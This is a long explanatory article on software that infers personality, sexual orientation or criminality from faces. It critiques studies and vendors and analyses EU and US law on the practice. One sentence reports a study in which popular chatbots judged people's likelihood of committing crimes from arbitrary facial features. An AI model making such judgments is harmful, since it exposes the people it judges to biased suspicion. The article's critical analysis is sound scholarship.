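Consent would mean more if applicants could choose another assessment with the same chance of success, and if the people making the decision didn't know who had chosen which. This is practical, since Kahn reports that in 2021 only about 20% of HireVue's customers used its automated scoring, while the rest had people review the videos. Large employers would object to the expense, because some interview thousands of applicants a day. But they could also drop the face from the automated score for everyone, as HireVue did, and applicants would no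 longer need to consent to having their faces scored.

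## What happens when police and border agencies predict conduct from faces?

A job applicant who objects to a face score can look for another employer, though this may be difficult. Someone who walks past a police camera or stands at a border usually has no such choice, and a bad score could lead to a search or an arrest. Police and border agencies are also less interested in predicting traits such as conscientiousness than in predicting what a person has done or will do.

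### Wu and Zhang's ID photos

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the best-known attempt to predict crime from faces, together with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang trained four kinds of classifier on ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom they labelled 730 as criminals. The photos of 330 of these men came from police notices about wanted suspects, so 45% of the "criminals" had not necessarily been convicted. A city police department supplied the rest of the criminals' photos under a confidentiality agreement, and the photos of the 1,126 non-criminals came from the web. The best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time, while labelling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

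Critics objected that the two groups' photos came from different sources, so a network could separate them without learning anything about crime. They also noticed that the non-criminals seemed to smile and wore white collars. Wu and Zhang answer that they cropped the clothes out of the pictures before training. But the crop kept the upper neck, and in the study of Danish politicians, shirt collars influenced the predictions even when the pictures were tightly cropped. Wu and Zhang also concede that they could not control for social class, and expect that accuracy would have dropped if they had.

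Their answer about smiles is weaker. They had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical non-criminal faces, only a somewhat more relaxed look, but a network could use even that difference to tell the two groups apart. In the criminals' photos the upper lip was about 20% more curved, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller. A slight smile flattens the lip and widens that angle, so both measurements may have picked up expression. The sources of the photos readily explain such a difference. The criminals' pictures were government ID photos, while organisations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the others for their websites, where people are supposed to look approachable.

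Wu and Zhang tested their result by assigning the labels at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, which shows that the classifiers had not simply memorised faces, but this doesn't resolve the objection about sources, because shuffling the labels also mixes up the sources. They then added visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras, and the network's accuracy fell to 77%, still well above 61%. Camera traces therefore can't explain everything, but the network could still have used facial expressions, which noise doesn't remove.

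They say they only wanted to know whether a machine could learn people's first impressions, and they strongly oppose any practical use. But the original paper presents the results as evidence for "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality", and its labels came from the authorities rather than from people's impressions.

### A retraction and a rejected paper

Another pair of researchers, Hashemi and Hall, reported an accuracy of 97%. Their *Retraction Note* (2020) withdrew the paper because they had not sought their ethics committee's approval before using human biometric data. Since that reason is procedural, someone who read only the notice might think the result still stood.

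Hashemi and Hall's results do not show that a network can recognise criminals from their faces, as *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) explains. The 5,000 "criminal" pictures were mugshots from NIST, which had digitised them from prints with one model of camera. The 5,000 "non-criminal" pictures came from five other collections, were taken of live people rather than prints, and were in a different file format. Hashemi and Hall had also converted them from colour to grey. The network could have used any of these differences to tell the two groups apart.

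To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier to separate 1,721 of the mugshots from 1,721 photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the early web collection. It was right 96% of the time. They then gave it 689 of the FERET research portraits, and it classed 63% of them as criminals.

Bowyer and colleagues also argue that no criminality detector could work. They imagine five photos of one person, taken before any thought of crime, while planning one, after committing it, in prison and after release. A developer has to label each photo. Labelling all five criminal implies that people are born criminals, and any other labelling implies that the plan, the act or the conviction changed the face. Practical Ethics' *Hide your face?* (2016) raises the same objection, that a face stays the same whether or not the person has committed a crime.

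This refutes the claim that software can detect guilt from a face, but a weak statistical link between looks and later convictions is still possible. Such a link could arise through poverty or through the way juries react to faces. Bowyer and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 study, with all its photos from one source, in which people guessed slightly better than chance, though its author suspected that much of this came from things other than the face. Bowyer and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record.

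In May 2020 Harrisburg University announced software that it said could tell from a picture of a face whether someone was likely to be a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be* (2020) quotes the announcement, which also said the software was intended to help law enforcement prevent crime. One of the three researchers was a former New York police officer. The university withdrew the press release after criticism and later reissued the same text, according to VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*.

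The Coalition for Critical Technology then organised an open letter against publication. It asked the publisher, Springer, to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and asked all publishers to refuse similar studies. The BBC's *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias* reports that 1,700 academics signed the letter. Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. An editor had rejected it on 16 June and told the researchers on 22 June, so by Springer's account peer review stopped the paper, not the letter.

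### What 89.5% accuracy would mean on the street

Suppose that a test really is right 89.5% of the time, for offenders and for everyone else, and that police use it on 100,000 people, 500 of whom are offenders. It flags about 448 of the offenders. It also flags 10.5% of the other 99,500 people, which is about 10,450. The share of offenders among the people it flags is

$$\frac{448}{448+10{,}450}\approx 0.04$$

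or 4%. For each offender it finds, the police would have to look into about 23 people who had done nothing, and they would still miss 52 offenders.

Wu and Zhang's network flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the non-criminals. Taking China's crime rate as 0.36%, they calculate that a man whom it flags has a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They offer this figure to calm critics who had read 89% as that chance. The arithmetic is right, but it is only reassuring if the police know it too. An officer who sees "criminal: 89% accurate" on a screen could easily make the same mistake.

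If 4% of the people a test flags are offenders, it is eight times better than picking people at random. That might help an agency decide whom to look at more closely, provided the test's accuracy holds up outside the laboratory. The classifier that scored 96% in its own test later flagged 63% of the FERET portraits. At that false-alarm rate, even a test that caught all 500 offenders would also flag about 62,700 other people. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be offenders, compared with 0.5% of the population.

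### An arrest label records what the police did

All these calculations depend on knowing who the offenders are. A mugshot shows only that the police arrested a person. Bowyer and colleagues found none of the words "criminal", "convicted" or "guilty" in the file that describes NIST's mugshots. Convictions are better evidence than arrests, but roughly 95% of American convictions come from plea deals, and 15% of the people whom courts later cleared had pleaded guilty.

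Arrests also depend on where the police look. Take two neighbourhoods with 500 offenders each. If the police arrest 200 in the one they patrol heavily and only 50 in the other, four fifths of the mugshots will show people from the first. A network trained on them will learn whatever distinguishes those residents' faces, such as skin colour or signs of poor health. Testing it on more mugshots from the same police force won't reveal the problem, because the 750 offenders the police never arrested count as innocent.

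If the police then act on the software's predictions, they will make more arrests among the same people and produce more labels of the same kind. EFF, an American digital rights group, calls this loop "a self-fulfilling prophecy" when describing older software that predicts crime by location. Santa Cruz, California, was among the first cities to try such software, in 2011, and its council voted unanimously to ban it in 2020.

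Wu and Zhang admit that accepting convictions without question was "a serious oversight", but argue that careful experts could produce objective labels and that machine learning could help detect human prejudice. Experts might correct some wrongful convictions, but it is hard to see how they would identify offenders who were never caught.

The open letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*, goes further and claims that nobody can build a criminality detector that isn't racially biased. This is probably right for software trained on American arrests, since the letter cites "countless studies" in which the legal system treated people of colour more harshly at every stage. The claim fits Wu and Zhang's study less well, because all the men were Chinese. The bias there may have been about class instead, since about half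 of the non-criminals had university degrees.

### What Faception has shown

The Israeli start-up Faception has offered governments predictions of conduct from faces since at least 2016. *Terrorist or pedophile?* (The Washington Post, 2016) reported that the company had built 15 classifiers, for types including terrorists, paedophiles, white-collar criminals and great poker players, and claimed 80% accuracy. Shai Gilboa, its chief executive and chief ethics officer, said that DNA determines personality and that the face reflects it. He promised never to give the public the classifiers for negative traits, and expected governments to combine the results with other sources.

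Faception, which sells the software, said it had a contract with a homeland security agency. Neither The Washington Post nor Computerworld's *Faception can allegedly tell if you're a terrorist* (2016) names the agency, and the Post quotes nobody from it and describes no case in which it used the software. IBTimes UK's *Terrorists and paedophiles to be spotted by new Israeli facial imaging technology* identifies the agency as "US Homeland Security", which neither of the other reports supports.

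The company's evidence is also thin. It said its software had classified nine of the 11 Paris attackers as terrorists without prior information about them. That result is meaningless without the number of innocent people the software would also have flagged, since software that flagged everyone would catch all 11. If ten in every million travellers were terrorists, a test that was 80% accurate for both terrorists and non-terrorists would flag eight terrorists and about 200,000 other people per million.

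A poker tournament gave a slightly better result. Gilboa said that Faception had named four of the 50 players as the likely best, and that two of them were among the three finalists. Random picks would do that well only about once in 70 tries. But a start-up that shared investors with Faception organised the event, and one success that a company chooses to publicise is weak evidence of how often it fails. An undated directory entry, *Faception*, lists the firm as active, with five staff and $625,000 in funding, the last of it raised in July 2016.

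Police use of face recognition is much better documented than police use of software that predicts conduct from faces. *Interpol builds huge database and IDs 126 terrorist suspects from face biometrics* (Burt, 2026) describes an operation that matched faces to known suspects. Matching known suspects is no evidence that software can recognise a future terrorist whom nobody suspects yet. Security agencies have reasons to keep their purchases quiet, so Faception may have had customers even though none has been confirmed. Officers may not need a vendor to get such predictions. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which popular chatbots relied on arbitrary facial features to judge how likely people were to commit crimes.

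### The lie detector at the border

The European Union paid for a trial of iBorderCtrl, software meant to detect from video whether travellers were lying during border checks, according to Biometric Update's *Show documents on public funding for biometric lie detector system*. Detecting a lie is closer to emotion recognition than to trait inference because lying is a passing act, but a border guard could use either result in much the same way. The evidence for such systems can be very weak. Andrews and colleagues describe a lie detector for remote job interviews whose developers reported high accuracy on just four participants.

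Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued in March 2019 to see iBorderCtrl's documents on ethics and legality. According to his own account, *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's General Court gave him a partial victory on 15 December 2021, allowing the public to see passages that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. The court also found that the EU agency in charge had not sufficiently justified some of its refusals, ARTICLE 19's *EU* reports. But Breyer says the court allowed information about iBorderCtrl itself to stay secret to protect commercial interests, including information about its legality, false positives and risk of discrimination. The Court of Justice rejected his appeal (Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret*) on 7 September 2023 (De Bandt's *Breyer Case*).

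Without the false-positive rate, no one can work out how many honest travellers the software would accuse. In The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning*, Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, asked how a person could contest the result of such a product. Travellers have very little basis for contesting a result if they can't find out how often the system is wrong.

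### When the state is the danger

In 2019, marketing material surfaced in which the Chinese company Hikvision claimed that one of its cameras could automatically distinguish Uyghurs, a minority in conflict with the government, from Han Chinese. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to argue that software for sorting people can lead to discrimination, or even deaths, whether or not its output is correct. The material shows what Hikvision thought it could sell, but doesn't by itself show how the police used the camera.

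Sexual orientation is harder to see than ethnicity, so software that claims to detect it is more tempting to a government that wants to punish people for it. Where same-sex relations are a crime, police with a national collection of ID photos could use such software to score every adult without their knowledge.

A model like Wang and Kosinski's could endanger gay men even though most of the men it flagged would be straight, because the police could act on only the highest scores. If the scores are bell-shaped and 60,000 of a million men are gay, about three quarters of the 1,000 men with the highest scores would be gay. The real share would probably be much lower, since the model learned from American dating photos and people present themselves differently in ID photos. But a man couldn't tell from the model's average accuracy whether his own score would be among the highest.

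Officials can use a score as a technical-looking reason to detain an opponent they already wanted to hold, even if they don't believe the software works. Police could also use a score to justify searching someone's phone, questioning their friends or holding them until they confess. If police then counted every confession as a correct prediction, including the false ones, the software would seem more accurate the more harshly they treated suspects.

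## What does European law allow and forbid?

Two European Union laws largely determine whether an employer, an app developer or a police force may score people by their faces. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much like other products and bans some uses. Both laws restrict guessing someone's politics much more than guessing their personality.

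### When does a face count as biometric data?

A photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and so is a score that software attaches to that person. A company that produces such scores therefore needs a legal basis under the GDPR, such as consent. Article 9 goes further and forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* quotes the list of these categories, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation and "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

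Under the GDPR, a face image becomes biometric data when technical processing turns it into something that allows or confirms the identification of one person. A portrait in a photo album doesn't meet that definition, but a face embedding normally does, because developers design it for matching. Article 9, however, covers biometric data only when it is processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Kachur and colleagues' system passes the 128 numbers in its face embedding to a second network to estimate conscientiousness, not to identify anyone, so on a literal reading the biometric part of Article 9 doesn't apply.

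Oddly, a gym that uses face embeddings to recognize members at the door needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception, but a gym that used the same embeddings to estimate how neurotic its members are might not. The second gym would still need an ordinary legal basis, and Article 9 would apply once it used the embeddings to identify whose scores it had.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR because it does not require unique identification, according to the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025). A face embedding that is not covered by the biometric part of GDPR Article 9 can therefore still fall under the AI Act's bans.

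### Sensitive data that nobody disclosed

The rest of the Article 9 list depends on what the data reveal, and the EU Court of Justice has read "reveal" broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests (case C-184/20). An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing data on sexual orientation, because readers can deduce from the name whether someone is gay or straight.

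A company that scores people's politics from their faces can't escape Article 9 by admitting that the scores are often wrong. Two later rulings make it hard to exempt face scores on the ground that they are only guesses, whereas a partner's name is strong evidence. In 2023, in a case about how Meta collects data on people's visits to other websites and apps (C-252/21), the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. In 2024, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though customers may be buying for someone else (C-21/23).

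None of these cases involved a face, and their reasoning must have a limit. Nearly every portrait hints at its subject's ethnicity, so if a hint were enough to trigger Article 9, a company would need an exception to print a staff directory with photos. A sensible limit would be to apply Article 9 when someone runs software on a photo to obtain the trait, but not when they only keep the photo. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports a position that fits this distinction: the European Data Protection Board, the EU's body of national privacy regulators, considers that an inference about a sensitive characteristic can itself be special category data.

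Article 9 also has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". Posting a portrait doesn't make public a political opinion that the person never stated. The Court reads this exception narrowly. The Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and in 2024 the Court held that this did not permit Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising (C-446/21).

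Personality isn't on the GDPR's list of special categories of data. A vendor that sold a neuroticism score as a sign of depression would be processing health data, but an ordinary Big Five score probably gets only the regulation's general protection.

### What a scored person can demand

As written, that general protection is still considerable. A company can't simply rely on consent, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely when they may lose the job by refusing. The main alternative is to claim a legitimate interest, but the company must then show that it needs the scores for that interest and that the interest outweighs the person's rights.

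A company that gets photos from a source other than the people in them, such as LinkedIn, must normally tell those people within a month that it has their data. They can ask for a copy of that data. The copy should include any personality score, because the Court of Justice decided in 2017 that even an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data (C-434/16). The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but it is hard to prove that a personality score is wrong.

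Objecting may work better. If the company relies on a legitimate interest, a person can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on consent, the person can withdraw it. Neither right is much use to someone who doesn't know the score exists, and a company that ignores its duty to tell people about it may well face no penalty.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when it decides on a loan. Companies that sell such scores therefore can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that they only supply a number and the customer makes the decision.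 The same reasoning should cover a vendor whose personality scores largely determine which applicants an employer invites. Such a vendor would need the applicant's explicit consent, a specific law that allows the automated decision, or a contract that makes it necessary.

A person subject to such a decision can also ask how it was made. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used her data (C-203/22). Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it would have to show them to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

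A vendor of face scores would find this awkward, because it can hardly explain what 128 numbers mean. It could test how the score changes when the same applicant takes off her glasses, roughly as the Bavarian journalists did with Retorio's software, but the result would be embarrassing. An employer can weaken this right by having a recruiter genuinely weigh the score against other evidence, because the decision may then no longer count as automated under Article 22.

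### Crime prediction and scraped faces

The AI Act covers any provider that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 5 contains the Act's bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines on the bans aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

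Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or an assessment of a person's personality traits and characteristics to predict their risk of committing a crime. The European Commission gives the example of police who predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another example is a tool that rates a child as likely to offend because a sibling or friend has a high score.

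The word "solely" limits the ban, which doesn't apply when software supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. To prevent abuse, the Commission wants any extra elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so adding a postcode to a face score shouldn't be enough to avoid the ban.

The guidelines also describe the banned predictions as, in principle, forward-looking. A vendor could therefore argue that software like Wu and Zhang's, which labels a man as already a criminal, makes no prediction about the future. This argument should fail, because the ban is meant to ensure that people are judged on what they have actually done, but the guidelines' wording gives it some support.

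Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or of security camera footage. The Commission's main example, which closely resembles Clearview, is a company that collects faces from social media, converts them into mathematical representations and lets users search them. The Commission adds that people don't agree to appear in such a database by publishing their own photos.

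This ban does little to restrict the photos that developers use to train trait models. The Commission excludes image collections used to train or test AI models without identifying the people in them. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover the two million pictures from searches such as "face photo", although the GDPR would still apply to them.

### Nervous or neurotic?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as covering job applicants and trial periods. It also reads "emotions" to include intentions, and limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, voice or way of typing. Inferring from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but only detecting the smile does not.

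An employer therefore may not use software to infer that an applicant is nervous, but this ban doesn't stop it from inferring that the applicant is neurotic. Psychologists do distinguish feelings from lasting traits, but the distinction is a poor measure of harm. A trait score can harm an applicant more because it describes what they are always like, rather than a nervous interview they can recover from. It is also less reliable than a judgment of nervousness if it is based on a few seconds of facial expression.

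Vendors can't rely entirely on the distinction between emotions and personality traits. The Commission warns them not to get around the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude". If a program first rates a face as anxious and then converts that rating into a neuroticism score, the first step alone probably breaks the law. The ban is much harder to apply to a network that computes a trait score directly from pixels, without rating anxiety first.

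Emotion recognition is lawful in staff training if the results don't reach the personnel department and can't affect promotion or other working conditions. A coaching service like Retorio's could therefore operate legally even if its software did infer emotions. Outside work and education, the AI Act mostly treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which means legal but regulated. The Act also lists lie detectors at borders as high-risk, so it does not by itself forbid a successor to iBorderCtrl.

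### The list that leaves out personality

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act comes closest to a ban on trait inference. It prohibits biometric categorisation systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to work out their race, politics, religion, philosophical convictions, sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban applies only if five conditions are all met. Someone must sell or use an AI system, and that system must carry out biometric categorisation, categorise individuals, do so from their biometric data, and aim to infer a characteristic on the list.

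Personality isn't on it, and neither is health, age or gender. The Commission says that biometric categorisation by any other characteristic protected under Article 9 of the GDPR is high-risk. That covers health but doesn't obviously cover personality:

| What software infers from a face | Special category data (GDPR) | Article 5(1)(g) ban | High-risk as biometric categorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
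| Political opinions | yes | yes | not applicable |
| Sexual orientation | yes | yes | not applicable |
| Health | yes | no | yes |
| Age or gender | no | no | unclear |
| Big Five personality | no | no | probably not |

The ban's boundaries are also uneven. The Commission says it covers software that claims to detect race from a voice, but not software that sorts people by skin colour. Guessing religion from tattoos counts as biometric categorisation, but categorising people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, does not. Even specialists find this hard to follow. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum seems to treat software that estimates age, gender and ethnicity as categorising whole groups, which would put it outside the ban, but the Commission lists it as an example of categorising individuals.

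Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act applies only to systems that use biometric data, and vision-language models often rely on the room rather than the person. If a model guesses someone's politics from a poster on the wall, the article doesn't apply, though the GDPR treats the guess as just as sensitive. A vendor whose model relies on shirt collars might try the same defence. It would have to show that the model doesn't use the face, which seems very hard for a network that takes a face embedding as its input.

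The exception for police is unclearly worded. The ban doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired sets of images "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, that could let police sort people by supposed religion. The Commission reads it more narrowly, with examples such as sorting images of child abuse by eye colour or scars to help identify victims. The narrow reading is surely better, because the literal one would exempt the users whose mistakes do the most damage.

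### When a personality score becomes a social score

Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, is the only ban that might cover personality scores outside policing. It applies to AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The ban applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did.

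Refusing someone a flat because of a conscientiousness score from a beach photo seems to fit the ban's condition about unrelated contexts. Refusing someone a job because of a score from a LinkedIn portrait fits it less well, since people post those portraits partly to find work. The bigger obstacle to applying the ban is its condition about time. The Commission says the assessment should not be just a one-off rating from a single, very specific context. This would give a good defence to a vendor that scored one photo once, but not to one that tracked a person's photos over several years. However, the Commission warns against using this condition to get around the ban, and it expects companies to show that their scoring is justified.

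### Hiring tools and the high-risk list

The AI Act's high-risk rules matter more for hiring than any of its bans. Annex III lists systems for recruiting people, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. A recruitment tool that scores personality is therefore high-risk because of its use in hiring, even though the same software might not count as high-risk biometric categorisation. Some listed systems can be exempt if they pose little risk, but not if they profile people, and estimating personality is profiling.

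The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for quality and bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also make the system appropriately accurate and declare how accurate it is. The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system and assign competent staff to oversee it.

None of these duties requires a personality score to predict job performance well. A vendor could honestly declare a correlation of 0.24 with questionnaire answers and argue that this is appropriate for a first screening. The duties would make weak scores easier to spot, which might deter some employers, but they would not forbid the use of such scores.

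The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a European version of the LinkedIn study could probably go ahead under the Act. The researchers would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Three cases

Suppose a Dutch retailer uses software to score applicants' conscientiousness from their interview videos. No ban clearly applies, as long as the software doesn't infer emotions. The GDPR is a bigger problem, because consent is doubtful and the retailer can't easily claim that it needs the scores when a questionnaire or work sample is more accurate and less intrusive. If the scores largely decide who gets an interview with a manager, Article 22 applies too. The practice is therefore probably unlawful in its usual form, but these rules are much harder to apply than a ban would be, because an applicant would have to discover the practice and complain,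 and a regulator or court would have to weigh the retailer's interests.

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act prohibits an app that guesses users' political views from a selfie. The Commission gives a very similar example, a system that analyses photos on a social media platform to send people targeted political messages. The ban applies even though the guesses are poor, because it depends on what the system is for.

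Consent is more contentious. Under the GDPR, a user could explicitly agree to have their politics inferred. The AI Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR, so the Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict between the two laws and asks for further guidance. The conflict seems less serious, because consent lifts only the GDPR's own prohibition. It doesn't give anyone a right to run an app that infers politics, so a company can obey both laws by not offering one. The Commission also considers that the AI Act further narrows what data protection law allows.

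A private person who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a friend's photo for their own amusement has no duties under the Act as a user. But the model's provider should not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and the Commission expects providers to build in safeguards. Legal compliance is therefore one reason for a chatbot to refuse to say whether someone in a photo is gay.

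Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act forbids police from scoring passers-by for criminality when the face is all they have, which makes this the clearest of the three cases. Police data come under the Law Enforcement Directive rather than the GDPR, and the directive separately forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of special category data. If officers already had evidence against a suspect, adding a face score would not necessarily be illegal, but the system would be classed as high-risk and an officer would have to be able to overrule it.

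The largest exemption is for national security. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Faception's terrorist classifier could fall outside the Act if the company sold it only to intelligence services. If the company also sold it to ordinary police, the Act would apply to it as a "dual use" system. The Act covers Frontex, the EU's border agency.

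The ban on crime prediction applies less clearly to shops. The Commission doesn't apply it to businesses that assess customers to protect their own interests, if any link to crime is incidental. If a supermarket scored every face for the risk of shoplifting, the link would be hard to describe as incidental, but the supermarket, unlike the police, wouldn't be preventing crime on the state's behalf.

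### The position in December 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that it would delay the rules for high-risk AI, including software that analyses CVs. The package contained separate proposals for the AI Act and for data protection, and only the AI Act changes have become law.

Those changes took effect on 27 July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include recruitment tools and biometric categorisation, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

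The delay may last much longer for some products. A high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a face-scoring tool for employers in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then leave the software alone, even if it has known biases. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

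The new law also extends permission to use special category data to find and correct bias. This could help someone check whether a personality model gives lower scores to one ethnic group. They may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work, and they must delete it afterwards.

The website *Digital Omnibus on AI* is not quite right to state that the law rolled back nothing already in force. Lawmakers left the bans on crime prediction, scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation intact, but they softened the Act's duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. They also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child abuse material. These new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 and do not concern trait inference.

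One transparency rule wasn't delayed. Since August 2026, anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system professionally has had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some police uses. The Act defines such a system as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data, and the categories don't have to be sensitive. Sorting applicants into high and low conscientiousness by their faces seems to qualify. For personality scores, this rule may be the most useful part of the Act until the end of 2027.

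The GDPR hasn't changed yet. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 but must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position as a simplification. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that they would clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, a way of making data harder to link to a person. Keeping the existing definition could affect companies that store embeddings without names, since a narrower one might have let some of them argue that the GDPR didn't apply.

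*Digitaler Omnibus* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal, now under negotiation, would weaken workers' data protection rights. It also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A job applicant who suspects that an employer scored their face would depend on the same kind of request.

The best-known European fines in this area are for practices related to inferring traits from faces. Regulators in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 over its face database, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints in 2022 for using AI to detect customers' emotions in recorded phone calls. The Hungarian case is the closer parallel because the bank was analysing people's emotions rather than identifying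 them. Regulators imposed all these fines under data protection law. The title of Koever's 2026 article on PimEyes translates as "A ban that nobody enforces", a warning against expecting the AI Act's bans to work without enforcement.

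## What do the laws of the United States and other countries allow and forbid?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR and no federal ban on guessing people's traits from their faces, so what a company may do depends largely on where the person lives. Someone in Illinois may be able to sue for $1,000 or more if a company scans their face without permission, while someone in most other states can't. American law also deals more with how companies collect face scans and whether their decisions discriminate than with which traits software may infer.

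### Illinois and the written release

The most important American law on face scans is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA. Before a private company collects someone's "biometric identifier", it must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, meaning a signed permission, which can be electronic. The company must publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell or otherwise profit from it, even with permission.

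The release that BIPA requires protects workers less than it seems to, because an employer may make signing it a condition of employment. European regulators doubt that such consent is freely given. BIPA also exempts state and local government agencies, so it wouldn't stop Illinois police from scoring faces.

BIPA matters because people can sue under it themselves. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees, without having to prove that the scan harmed them. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. Lawmakers responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same data by the same method. This cut the maximum damages for a company that negligently scanned 10,000 applicants three times each from $30 million to $10 million. The Seventh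 Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled on 1 April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

### Does a scan count if it identifies nobody?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act counts a "scan of hand or face geometry" as a biometric identifier. A vendor that scores people's conscientiousness from face photographs could argue that its scans aren't identifiers, because the vendor never tries to identify anyone.

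The leading case on this argument is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature, compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends, then deleted it. A lower court had thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with the company.

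Zellmer still lost. The judges held that an identifier must be able to identify someone, and that on the evidence a face signature could not identify a non-user. Zellmer had pointed out that the signature could predict age and gender. The judges replied that knowing someone's gender only narrows the search to about half the population. (The software had also matched Zellmer to a woman.)

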